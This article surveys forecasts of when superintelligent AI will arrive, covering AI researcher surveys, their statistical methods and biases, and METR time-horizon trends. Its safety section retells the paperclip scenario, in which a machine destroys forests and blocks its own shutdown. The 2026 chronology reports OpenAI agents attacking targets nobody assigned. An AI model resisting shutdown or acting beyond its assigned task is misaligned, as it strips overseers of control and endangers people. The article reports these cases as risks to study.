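# How long until superintelligent machines? Forecasts of the lead time, and why some AI researchers dismiss the safety problem

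## What is being forecast and what the safety problem is

A superintelligent machine is a hypothetical machine that would greatly outperform the best humans at practically every intellectual task. AI researchers' estimates of when someone will build one range from the next few years to the next century. Researchers also disagree about whether it would endanger people. Some have argued that such machines are so far off that nobody needs to work on the danger yet.

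In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, published in October 2019, the computer scientist Stuart Russell compared the arrival of superintelligence to an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069. He argued that nobody would wait until 2068 to start on a defence, because nobody can say in advance how long one takes to build. The comparison is open to dispute, since astronomers can measure an asteroid decades ahead, whereas an engineer in 1976 could hardly have described the AI systems of 2026, let alone fixed their faults. Even so, if everyone knew that superintelligence would arrive in exactly 50 years, they could not tell whether safety work could wait without comparing those 50 years with the time needed to solve the safety problem and put the solution into practice.

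Real forecasters are also nowhere near certain of a date, and they often have different machines in mind.

### Four names for the target

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the loosest term, and means a machine about as capable as humans across most intellectual work. For example, a program would be an AGI if it did the desk work of ordinary accountants, translators and programmers about as well as they do and could pick up a new office job when given one, even if it could not do physical work such as wiring a house. It would not be a superintelligence, because the best accountants would still outperform it.

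The term high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) comes from surveys of AI researchers that AI Impacts, a research project, has run since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", excluding work such as jury service, where being human is itself the advantage. "Every task" includes physical work such as plumbing. Different machines can do different tasks, so a fleet of narrow devices, one that reads X-rays, one that lays bricks and so on through every task, would reach HLMI without including an AGI or superintelligence.

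Full automation of labour (FAOL) is the point at which machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Whether the fleet would also reach FAOL depends on what counts as a task. A doctor's job contains hundreds of tasks, plus the work of choosing the next one and combining the results. If that extra work counts as a task, reaching HLMI also means reaching FAOL. Otherwise, the fleet has reached HLMI but still cannot replace the doctor.

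A scenario with FAOL but no HLMI, AGI or superintelligence is just as contrived. For example, a manufacturer might build a dedicated robot for every occupation, each slightly better than the human worker and useless at anything else. None of these robots would be an AGI or a superintelligence, and HLMI would not be reached either if some tasks, such as an obscure parlour game, belonged to no occupation. Grace and colleagues call HLMI and FAOL "quite similar", yet their respondents put the two about 70 years apart.

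A program that reasons better than the best mathematicians and strategists would be superintelligent even if it had no body and cost more to run than the people it outperformed, but HLMI and FAOL would still be in the future. It would also count as an AGI on the plain definition, because it exceeds human level, though it might not on a stricter one. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) surveyed a standing panel about an AGI that beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, is commercially available, and costs at most five times the equivalent human labour. A superintelligence that its developer never sold would not meet this definition.

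The four terms do not form an ordered scale, and studies define the same term differently. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) defines HLMI as machines that beat the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks, a much lower bar than every task. Cybernews, a news site, polled 103 AI researchers in October 2026. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22.3% of them said that AGI already exists, and 5.9% said that superintelligence does. The sample is small, but it is hard to see why a fifth of any group of specialists would say AGI exists unless they took the term to mean something fairly modest.

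Forecasters can also be predicting different stages of the same development. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted largely by language models and checked by people, distinguishes three stages: the first system with a capability, its spread into products, and measurable effects on society. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. The earliest stage matters most for safety, because a dangerous system can do damage before anyone sells it.

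### What a forecast of a date contains

A careful forecaster spreads her probability over many years. Her forecast is usually summarized by the dates by which she thinks superintelligent machines are 10%, 50% and 90% likely to have arrived. The 50% date is her median forecast. Headlines tend to report only the median, but readers can learn little from it about the chance of arrival in earlier years.

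A worked example makes this concrete. Suppose a forecaster thinks that each year brings the same 2.85% chance of arrival, provided the machine has not arrived already. The probability that it arrives within $t$ years is then

$$F(t) = 1 - 0.9715^{t}.$$

Her probability that the machine will have arrived reaches 10% in less than four years, 25% in ten years, 50% in 24 years and 90% in about 80 years. She could accurately say that the machine is probably decades away, or that there is a one in four chance of it arriving within ten years.

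Real surveys show a similar spread. In aggregate, respondents to the AI Impacts survey of autumn 2023 gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. The next round brought the median forward to 2042, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The spread was even wider in the 2016 survey, for which *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a 10% chance of full automation of labor (FAOL) within 20 years and a 50% chance within 122 years. Someone planning around the 122-year figure alone would have missed the 10% chance within 20 years.

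Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three points, then averaged the curves to get the group's forecast. This average combines each person's own uncertainty with the disagreement between people. A group forecast of a 10% chance by 2027 could mean that nearly everyone gave it about 10%, or that a small minority was almost sure and the rest ruled it out.

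AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends that short summaries give two points on the probability curve instead of the median. For example, it summarises the forecast for automating all tasks or occupations as a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

These dates are also conditional. Grace and colleagues told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. The Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely it was that most of its panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if they did, in what year. The experts' median answers were 80% and 2050. Multiplying 80% by the even chance implied by a median year gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050, so the unconditional median is later than 2050. The 40% is approximate because the product of two medians need not equal the median of the products.

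### The safety problem

The safety problem is how to ensure that machines more capable than people do what people want and stay under human control. This is distinct from misuse of AI by criminals or governments. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) classes loss of control with malfunctions and treats malicious use separately. Russell traces the difficulty to what he calls the standard model of AI, in which designers give a machine a fixed objective and it finds whatever actions best achieve that objective. Nobody knows how to write down everything that people care about, so the objective will leave things out. When the machine is weak, the omission is a nuisance that someone corrects, but the owners of a machine that plans better than they do may have no chance to correct it.

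The standard illustration is a paperclip machine, made famous by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. The blogger Scott Alexander retells it in his Slate Star Codex review of Russell's *Human Compatible*. An owner orders a very powerful machine to make as many paperclips as possible. It bulldozes forests to dig mines, because the order did not mention forests. It makes the clips uselessly small, because that raises the count. It also stops people from switching it off, because it can't make paperclips when it is off. None of this requires malice or a fear of death. The owner can add exceptions (kill nobody, do not block the off switch), but Bostrom spends much of his own book explaining why such exceptions fail.

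A superintelligent machine might realise what its owner meant, but that would change its behaviour only if its objective gave weight to what the owner meant. Bostrom calls this idea the orthogonality thesis, which states that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Russell's example is a self-driving car, which does not start refusing addresses divisible by 17 as its driving improves. The thesis concerns only what is possible. Much of the reasonable disagreement is about how likely engineers are to end up with a badly wrong goal in practice.

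Russell proposes dropping the fixed objective. The machine would treat instructions as evidence about what a person wants and would never be quite sure that it had understood. An owner who reaches for the off switch supplies more evidence, which gives the machine a reason to let itself be switched off. The idea is attractive but unfinished. The machine has to start with some range of things the person might want. If the range is too narrow, it can never learn the truth, and if the range is too wide, it never learns anything general. In 2019, as Slate Star Codex notes, Russell admitted that there was "no working example" of a system that handles this, which partly explains why nobody could give a firm estimate of the time needed.

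### Three questions that people run together

The debate about AI safety involves three questions: when superintelligent machines will arrive, whether they are dangerous, and whether work on the danger is useful now. People often switch between these questions within a sentence, but answering one does not settle the others.

Russell quotes Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, as saying that AIs will have no destructive drives unless people build them in. Whether LeCun is right doesn't depend on whether the machines come in 2030 or 2130. By contrast, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%, an estimate not tied to a date. Andrew Ng, another prominent AI researcher, compared worrying about the problem to worrying about overpopulation on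 Mars. Russell takes Ng to mean that the machines are far off, not that they will be harmless when they come. Russell himself is willing to suppose a distant date, but he wants work on safety to begin at once.

Stranger combinations of views are also coherent. Someone who believes superintelligence will be deadly can still think safety research is useless, either because the machines are five years away and there is no time left for it, or because they are a century away and nobody knows yet what they will look like. Someone else can expect things to go well and still fund the research, much as people insure houses they do not expect to burn down. Many researchers are close to this last position. In the 2023 survey, 68.3% thought good outcomes more likely than bad, and almost half of those still gave at least a 5% chance to something as bad as human extinction.

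Getting from one answer to another requires an extra premise. For example, "superintelligence is far off" implies "there is no point in working on safety yet" only if the safety work will take little time, or if early work will not carry over to the machines people eventually build. Either premise might be true, but each needs its own argument.

People who disagreed about when superintelligence would arrive and how dangerous it would be have sometimes agreed on what to do. Russell ends his chapter on the debate with a quotation, repeated on Slate Star Codex, in which both "skeptics" and "believers" recommend not panicking, not banning AI research, and having a few bright people work on the preliminary problems. The quip was fair in 2019, but by 2026 many believers were asking for much more.

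### A short chronology

The worry is about as old as the field. Alan Turing said in a 1951 radio talk that a machine might out-think people, and that people should feel humbled as a species even if they could keep it subservient by cutting the power at strategic moments. In 1965 his wartime colleague I. J. Good added that such a machine could design better machines. The subject then received little attention for decades. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) made the case at book length and brought it to a wide public.

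A public quarrel followed, in which Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk issued warnings about AI and Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, accused them of Luddism. Ng made his remark about Mars in 2015. In 2016 a panel of AI researchers wrote in the AI100 study that superhuman robots were not on the horizon and probably not possible. Russell complained that the panel offered no argument or evidence for this claim. The same year Etzioni asked fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence when superintelligence would arrive. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) reports that 193 fellows received the question. Etzioni's survey drew a rebuttal over what a distant date implies.

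In 2023 the people building the systems began to issue warnings. An open letter in March asked for a six-month pause in training the largest models. In May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

The calls of 2026 went further. In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned with the warning quoted in the title of Chivers (2026), *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’*. Days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace. The Irish Times' *‘I told you so’ will be too late* (2026) quotes his two reasons, that AI had been speeding up its own development since the summer and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack.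 He wanted outside evaluators inside the companies, common limits agreed between firms, and talks between governments. The New Indian Express' *Why tech leaders call for slower AI development worldwide* records that he was backed by Sam Altman of OpenAI, Musk, and Demis Hassabis of Alphabet, Google DeepMind's parent company. World leaders also raised the issue at the United Nations that month. Anthony Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed their calls on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, and asked for practical solutions. In late November, after the head of Meta said that superintelligence "is arriving", Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* (2026) reported louder demands for a halt.

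The Week's *Tech leaders, lawmakers call for AI slowdown* collects several responses from opponents in September. President Trump called the warnings a hoax and said the United States had to beat China. House Speaker Mike Johnson said industries could regulate themselves. *National Review* suspected the leading firms of wanting rules that would entrench them. The Irish Times found that suspicion natural, though it supported a slowdown. None of the opponents quoted there argued that the machines were too far off to matter.

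## What surveys of AI researchers say about the date

In 1972 Donald Michie, a founder of AI research in Britain, asked 67 British and American computer scientists how long computers would take to reach the intelligence of an adult human. They could choose 5, 10, 20, 50 or more than 50 years. Hardly anyone chose 5 or 10, and the rest split fairly evenly among the longer options. This was an informal poll of a tiny field. Later pollsters have reached far more people and asked for probabilities, but the answers still vary about as widely.

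Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013: people at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, people at conferences on AGI, members of the Greek AI association, and the 100 most-cited authors in the field. Of the 549 people invited, 170 (31%) replied. The survey asked when machines would be able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The median answers were a 50% chance by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075. The 2040 date is early largely because 72 of the 170 replies came from the AGI conferences, whose attendees are more likely than most people to think AGI is coming. The most-cited authors gave a median of 2050 for a 50% chance, though only 29 of them replied.

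The survey behind *Forecasting AI Progress* went out in 2019 to 2,652 researchers with papers at NeurIPS and ICML, the two main machine-learning conferences. Grace and colleagues count 524 participants, a response rate of about 20%. The combined forecast was a 50% chance by 2060. Three years earlier, the first AI Impacts survey had produced a combined forecast of 2061 for machines that beat human workers at every task. The 2019 survey set a much lower bar, so its date should have been noticeably earlier. Researchers' forecasts may have moved later in the meantime, but it is at least as likely that respondents did not read the definitions closely.

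### The AI Impacts series

AI Impacts has run its survey four times. It invites researchers who have recently published at leading venues. In 2016 and 2022 these were NeurIPS and ICML, and the 2023 and 2024 surveys added ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI and the journal JMLR. The table shows the dates by which the combined forecast gives a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and of full automation of labour (FAOL).

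| Round | Respondents | Response rate | HLMI | FAOL | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| Summer 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The dates for the first three rounds are from Grace and colleagues. AI Impacts gives the number of respondents for the 2024 round on its website and calls that survey the largest of its time, although the same page lists 2,778 respondents for 2023. The 2042 and 2098 dates come from the Hungarian news site Portfolio, which reported the results when they came out in September 2026. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, got 2,052 replies, and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake.

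Portfolio gives 2059 as the HLMI date in the 2022 round, whereas the table uses 2060, from Grace and colleagues. The difference is probably rounding, because they also describe the 2022 forecast as 37 years away, and 37 years from the summer of 2022 is 2059. The 2016 date for FAOL has a similar discrepancy, since the 122 years in the original paper would make it 2138. Both discrepancies are small compared with the other uncertainties in these numbers.

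The lead time to high-level machine intelligence fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 years in 2024. Eight years of that drop reflect the passage of time, and the other 19 come from researchers changing their minds. Most of that change in opinion happened in the fourteen months between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT and AI became front-page news. The 2023 round drew on more conferences, but this does not seem to explain the change, because respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML made up 58% of the sample and their opinions were very similar to everyone else's.

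It is less clear that researchers had learned something specific about the route to HLMI. Both rounds included the same 32 narrower milestones, such as folding laundry and writing simple Python code. On average, the forecast dates for these moved only one year earlier, while HLMI moved 13 years and FAOL 48. Some difference is expected, because near dates have less room to move than distant ones. But 11 of the 32 milestones moved later, and of the 18 that AI Impacts had also used in 2016, 15 now had later dates than they did then. A researcher who now expects laundry-folding later than she used to, but the automation of everything much sooner, may have good reasons, but she may also have been influenced by how impressive a chatbot seemed.

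### How thousands of answers become one date

The survey teams fit a curve to each respondent's three answers and then average the curves. The headline date is the year in which that average reaches 50%, rather than a date that respondents give themselves.

Averaging curves can give surprising results even with two people. Suppose that respondent A spreads her probability evenly over the next 20 years and respondent B spreads his evenly over the next 100. A's median is 10 years and B's is 50. For the first 20 years, the averaged curve is

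$$G(t) = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{t}{20} + \frac{t}{100}\right) = \frac{3t}{100},$$

which reaches 50% when $t = 50/3$, or about 16.7 years. The average of the two medians would have been 30 years. The combined date is much closer to A's because her curve rises five times as fast. By year 16.7 she is 83% sure that the machines have arrived and B is 17% sure, which averages to 50%. After year 20 her curve is flat at 100%, and B alone determines how long the tail is. The combined forecast reaches 90% only after 80 years.

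If a third respondent, C, agrees with B in every detail, the averaged curve reaches 50% at 25 years, even though two of the three people have a median of 50. If the analyst took the middle curve in each year instead of the average, the answer would be 50 years and A's opinion would have no effect. Which method is better depends on what A knows. The average gives some weight to a minority with an unusual view, which is sensible if the minority might be right, but the result may describe a view that nobody holds.

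In the 2016 survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, a minority who expected early dates also pulled the combined forecast earlier. The median answer gave full automation of labor (FAOL) a 10% chance within 50 years, but the combined curve reached 10% after only 20.

Tom Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 data for AI Impacts and tested how much these choices matter. He found that the type of curve made little difference. AI Impacts had used the gamma distribution, which has two adjustable parameters and so can't generally pass through three points. In one bad case, a respondent gave an event a 90% chance of happening within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave it a 99.98% chance. But most of the fits were acceptable, and replacing them with curves that passed through every point hardly changed the combined forecast.

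The method of combining the curves mattered more. Adamczewski preferred the middle curve to the average, though he called his confidence that this was an improvement "very low". He also pointed out that averaging the years themselves does not work. In the 2023 data, the median number of years until FAOL would be 50% likely is 70, but the mean is about 784,000 because a few respondents gave enormous numbers.

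He was more confident that reports of the survey should show how much respondents disagree. Earlier charts had a narrow band around the combined curve, which a casual reader could mistake for the range of expert opinion. The band shows how precisely the survey measured the average, and it narrows as more people reply, even if they disagree just as much. A band containing 95% of the individual curves would have covered almost the whole chart. For FAOL, respondents' probabilities for 2080 and 2100 fall into two large clusters, one near zero and the other near one, so a combined forecast of about 50% for those years poorly describes what most respondents think.

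### Why similar targets have such different dates

In every round of the survey, the forecast date for full automation of labor (FAOL) has been more than 50 years later than the date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). HLMI covers every task and FAOL covers every occupation, so if an occupation is just a set of tasks, FAOL should come no later than HLMI. Grace and colleagues call the gap surprising and say they do not know the reason.

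Mostly different people answered the two questions. In 2023, 1,714 respondents gave dates for HLMI and 774 for FAOL. But AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so it would take a remarkable coincidence for the people who expect later dates to land in the FAOL group in all four rounds.

The instructions also differed, since only the HLMI respondents were told to assume that science continues without major disruption. Someone worried about wars or bans on AI might therefore give a later date for FAOL. A rough calculation suggests that this can't be the main cause. In the 2023 forecasts, the chance of HLMI reaches 80% in about 2110, around the same time that the chance of FAOL reaches 50%. For disruption to explain that gap, respondents would have to see a nearly 40% chance that it would stop automation for good. Even then, the rest of the curve would not fit. Cutting the HLMI forecast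 by the same proportion implies a 31% chance of FAOL by 2047, but the actual forecast does not reach 20% until 2051.

The order of the questions is a more promising explanation. Before giving a date for FAOL, respondents had to say when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. AI Impacts then asked them to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, and to estimate when that would happen. They therefore had a hard-to-automate occupation in mind when they reached the FAOL question. Respondents to the HLMI question weren't asked about occupations first, so they may well have pictured "every task" as a typical task, such as writing a report or assembling a chair, and forgotten about the hardest ones.

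Respondents may also think of an occupation as more than its tasks. A doctor has to take responsibility for her decisions, and patients have to accept her. AI Impacts told both groups to ignore whether anyone would adopt the machines, but that instruction is easier to follow when thinking about reading an X-ray than about the whole medical profession. If so, the FAOL dates are partly forecasts of social change, and the HLMI dates are closer to what matters for safety. No published experiment has separated this explanation from the effect of question order. AI Impacts could do so fairly cheaply by giving some respondents the HLMI question after the list of occupations, and others the FAOL question without the list.

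Commentators also mix up the definitions. When Sarma and colleagues describe the gap, they define HLMI as a machine that can do most human professions as well as a typical human. That was Müller and Bostrom's definition, and it is far easier to meet than the one AI Impacts used.

A smaller change of wording also moves the dates. AI Impacts gives half of its respondents a set of probabilities and asks for the years, and gives the other half a set of years and asks for the probabilities. In 2023, people who named years put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, and people who named probabilities put it 34 years away. The effect is just as strong for individual jobs. Among respondents asked for the chance that machines could replace retail salespeople by 2043, the median answer was 50%. Among those asked for the year in which the chance would reach 50%, about 85% chose 2043 or earlier.

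Large groups can forecast well even when individuals guess poorly, as Grace and colleagues note, because the errors cancel when some people guess too high and others too low. Errors caused by a question's wording don't cancel, because the wording pushes everyone who reads it in the same direction. Surveying another ten thousand researchers would measure the answer to each wording more precisely, but it wouldn't show which answer to believe.

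Adamczewski's remedy was to treat the two targets as different wordings of one question and pool the answers with equal weight, which gives a 50% chance by 2073. A single figure makes it harder for people to quote whichever date suits them, and they do seem to pick one. Of 20 articles he checked that cited the 2023 survey, seven reported a date for either target. Six gave only the HLMI date, one gave both, and none gave only the later FAOL date. But 2073 is a compromise between answers that can't both be right, and there is no particular reason to expect the truth to lie in the middle.

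AI Impacts also estimates the date by asking the same respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI has covered since they started working in it. If an area has covered a third of the distance in ten years, then at the same rate it has 20 years left. In 2023 the median result was 19 years, much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 years for FAOL. This is only mild support for the earlier date, because human level in image recognition or translation is a lot less than human level in everything. However, the calculation ignores any speeding up of progress, which most respondents said they had seen and which would shorten the estimate.

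The gap between the two forecasts is narrow for the earliest dates, which matter most to anyone deciding whether safety work can wait. The 2023 respondents gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and of FAOL by 2037, a difference of ten years. The difference grows to 69 years at 50% and to more than seven centuries at 80%. The surveys are therefore little help in judging whether full automation is more likely to come in this century or the next, but on either wording the combined forecast gives it at least a 10% chance within a couple of decades. Much of that chance comes from a minority of respondents. Among those asked for the probability of FAOL within 20 years, the median answer was 2% and the average was 12%.

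Changes between rounds are also easier to trust than the dates, because the wording stays the same and its effect should be similar each time. The forecast dates for HLMI and FAOL both moved earlier in 2023 and again in 2024. Between 2016 and 2022, the HLMI date moved one year earlier, while the FAOL date moved 28 years later.

### Who answers, and when

Critics of the series often start with the response rate, which has fallen in every round. In 2023, 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted responded. If half of these respondents held some opinion and nothing were known about the other 85%, the share of the whole group with that opinion could be anywhere from 7.5% to 92.5%.

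The real error is probably much smaller. Grace and colleagues reply that a 15% response rate is normal for a survey of this size. Across 199 surveys the median rate was 26%, but larger mailings get lower rates, and the expected rate for a survey sent to more than 20,000 people is about 10%. AI Impacts' *FAQ* compares the survey with one of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues, which had a response rate of 4%. These comparisons show that AI Impacts ran its survey competently, but a low response rate can bias a survey even if low rates are normal.

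AI Impacts' other replies to the concern that its respondents were unrepresentative are stronger. In 2023 it found email addresses for 92% of the authors it wanted to reach. It paid respondents to the main survey because more people had responded in paid pilot groups than in unpaid ones. The invitation said little about the subject, to avoid attracting people with strong views about the future of AI. Of those who started the survey, 95% finished, so few can have quit because they objected to the questions. Most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, but AI Impacts could only compare groups using facts it could look up, such as where people work and how often they are cited. It couldn't look up when nonrespondents expect HLMI.

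Only 7.6% of the 2023 respondents said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive. Grace and colleagues cite this as evidence that enthusiasts and campaigners did not dominate the survey, and it is good evidence. It also means that over 90% of the forecasts came from people who had relevant expertise in training neural networks but had not thought extensively about the date.

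The forecast dates may also depend on whom AI Impacts invites. Sarma and colleagues warn that surveys of AI researchers may contain too many people who are optimistic about what the field can do, since people who think a field is going nowhere tend not to join it. This would make the dates too early. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those who took it in North America. A survey with a different mix of countries would therefore produce a different date even if nobody changed their opinion.

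The shortage of people from the leading AI companies probably has the opposite effect. According to Portfolio, the survey's authors think these researchers are under-represented because their employers publish less and less at the venues AI Impacts uses to find people. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers from companies and universities, held in August and September 2025. The academics were more sceptical that AI would bring about explosive growth. This suggests that the survey's date would be earlier if more company researchers took part, though 25 interviews can't show by how much. It's unclear whether the earlier date would be more accurate. Company researchers have seen systems that outsiders have not, but they also tend to have believed in the project enough to join, and many have a financial stake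 in it.

AI Impacts has a good answer to complaints about the wording of its extinction question, because four versions got similar results, but it has no such answer for the dates. To their credit, Grace and colleagues say plainly that the wording effects count against the accuracy of the forecasts.

The 2024 answers were also about 21 months old when they came out, so the respondents could not take account of anything that happened in 2025 or 2026. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, only fourteen months apart, the forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier. A reader in late 2026 who takes 2042 as AI researchers' current forecast is assuming that they have barely changed their minds since December 2024.

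The Cybernews poll of October 2026 is more recent but much weaker evidence. According to Playtech, 22.3% of its 103 respondents thought that AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years, and 19.4% expected it in three to five, which together make up about two thirds of respondents. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. This is a far lower bar than HLMI, so the poll does not show that HLMI is now expected much sooner. More than half of the respondents also thought that AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough, which is hard to reconcile with so many early dates. Answers about superintelligence were again more spread out, with 20.6% expecting it in six to ten years and 12.7% thinking it might take more than 25.

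## Estimates from measured trends, forecasting panels and models

Some forecasts come from asking researchers when they think machines will overtake people. Others come from extending measured trends in what AI systems can do, modelling how progress happens, or asking people with a good record of forecasting other events.

### METR's time horizon

The best-known measurement comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR collects tasks, mostly in software, and times skilled people on them. If a programmer needs four hours to fix a bug, METR counts the fix as a four-hour task, however long an AI system takes.

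The tasks have to cover a very wide range of difficulty because no single test suited both GPT-2, a 2019 language model that could barely write a coherent paragraph, and the models of 2025. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR therefore combined three sets of tasks. One has 66 small programming tasks that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, and another has research problems on which experts can make progress for eight hours.

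METR then runs each AI system on the tasks and, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out, fits a logistic curve to its successes and failures. One way to write the curve is

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{b}},$$

where $p(t)$ is the system's chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person time $t$, and $b$ controls how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When $t = h$ the chance is exactly 50%, so METR calls $h$ the system's 50% time horizon. A system with a two-hour horizon fails half of the two-hour tasks, and it may finish the others in minutes.

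*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists a horizon of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. The horizon rose to 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). In May 2026 METR put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. METR cautioned that measurements at that level are noisy, according to *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* (Faster, Please!).

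Forecasters disagree about how fast the horizon is growing. METR originally estimated that it doubled every seven months. *METR Time Horizons* puts the growth at about threefold a year before 2024 and tenfold a year since, or a doubling every 3.6 months. Lee's figures show a similar change, from a doubling about every 6.3 months between GPT-4 and o1 to one about every 3.7 months between o1 and GPT-5. Lee warns that the jump to Claude Opus 4.6 could be a statistical artefact, but the faster pace was visible before that model came out.

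Part of the earlier growth may have been easier than it looked. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that each doubling of human time adds the same difficulty. He found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI systems. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The best models had already passed this easy stretch by the end of 2024, so the stretch can't explain why growth has been faster since.

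A bigger problem is that METR has been running out of hard tasks. To find the task length at which a system fails half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the system fails. In January 2026 METR (2026) raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Weeks later, its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the larger set as nearly saturated. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR, adds that the human times for the longest tasks are often guesses. She gives the 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's half-failure length as 5.3 to 66 hours.

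METR has since added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), its update of 20 November 2026, evaluates publicly available models on work relevant to AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still growing exponentially, but the models are weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding.

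### Extending the trend

If the horizon doubles every $d$ months, the number of months it takes to grow from $h_0$ to $h_1$ is

$$d \times \log_2\left(\frac{h_1}{h_0}\right).$$

If the 50% horizon was exactly 16 hours in May 2026, a working month (about 167 hours) was 3.4 doublings away and a working year (about 2,000 hours) was 7. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that Mythos Preview's 80% horizon, the length of task it completes four times out of five, was only 3 hours and 6 minutes. The table gives the dates for both starting points.

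| Horizon | Target | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | Working month | July 2027 (14 months) | May 2028 (24 months) |
| 50% success | Working year | September 2028 (28 months) | June 2030 (49 months) |
| 80% success | Working month | April 2028 (23 months) | September 2029 (40 months) |
| 80% success | Working year | June 2029 (37 months) | October 2031 (65 months) |

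Requiring 80% success instead of 50% delays each date by nine or ten months on the fast trend and about 16 months on the slow one. This assumes that the 50% and 80% horizons grow at the same rate, which has been roughly true so far. The choice of doubling time matters more. It moves the date for tasks that take a working year by about two years.

### From long tasks to superintelligence

It is tempting to read the table as a forecast of superintelligence, but that takes several further assumptions.

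The length of task a system can handle depends on how reliable it must be. If Mythos Preview completes half of all 16-hour tasks and 80% of those lasting 3.1 hours, its fitted curve implies a 91% success rate on one-hour tasks and 99% only on tasks of about four minutes. The four-minute figure is far outside the range where the data constrain the curve, so it could easily be wrong by a large factor. Even so, it would be misleading to say that such a system "can do two days of work". An employer can accept a 50% failure rate when failures are obvious and the task is easy to retry, but not when someone must check two days of work to find out whether it failed.

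The tasks are also neater than most jobs. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR timed a small, biased sample of people on contrived tasks. He quotes METR's own list of differences from real work: a computer can score every task automatically, no other agents are involved, few tasks require careful use of a limited resource, and mistakes have consequences in few of them. He concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. That seems too strong, because AI systems that went from 4-minute to 12-hour programming tasks in three years have clearly gained something useful. But his objections do count against treating the horizon as the length of an ordinary job.

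Data from inside the AI companies support him on this point. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its agents complete its own researchers' tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. In October the agents still failed more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks, five months after METR had estimated one model's time horizon at 16 hours or more. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares time horizons at 80% success and puts METR-style estimates at 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's.

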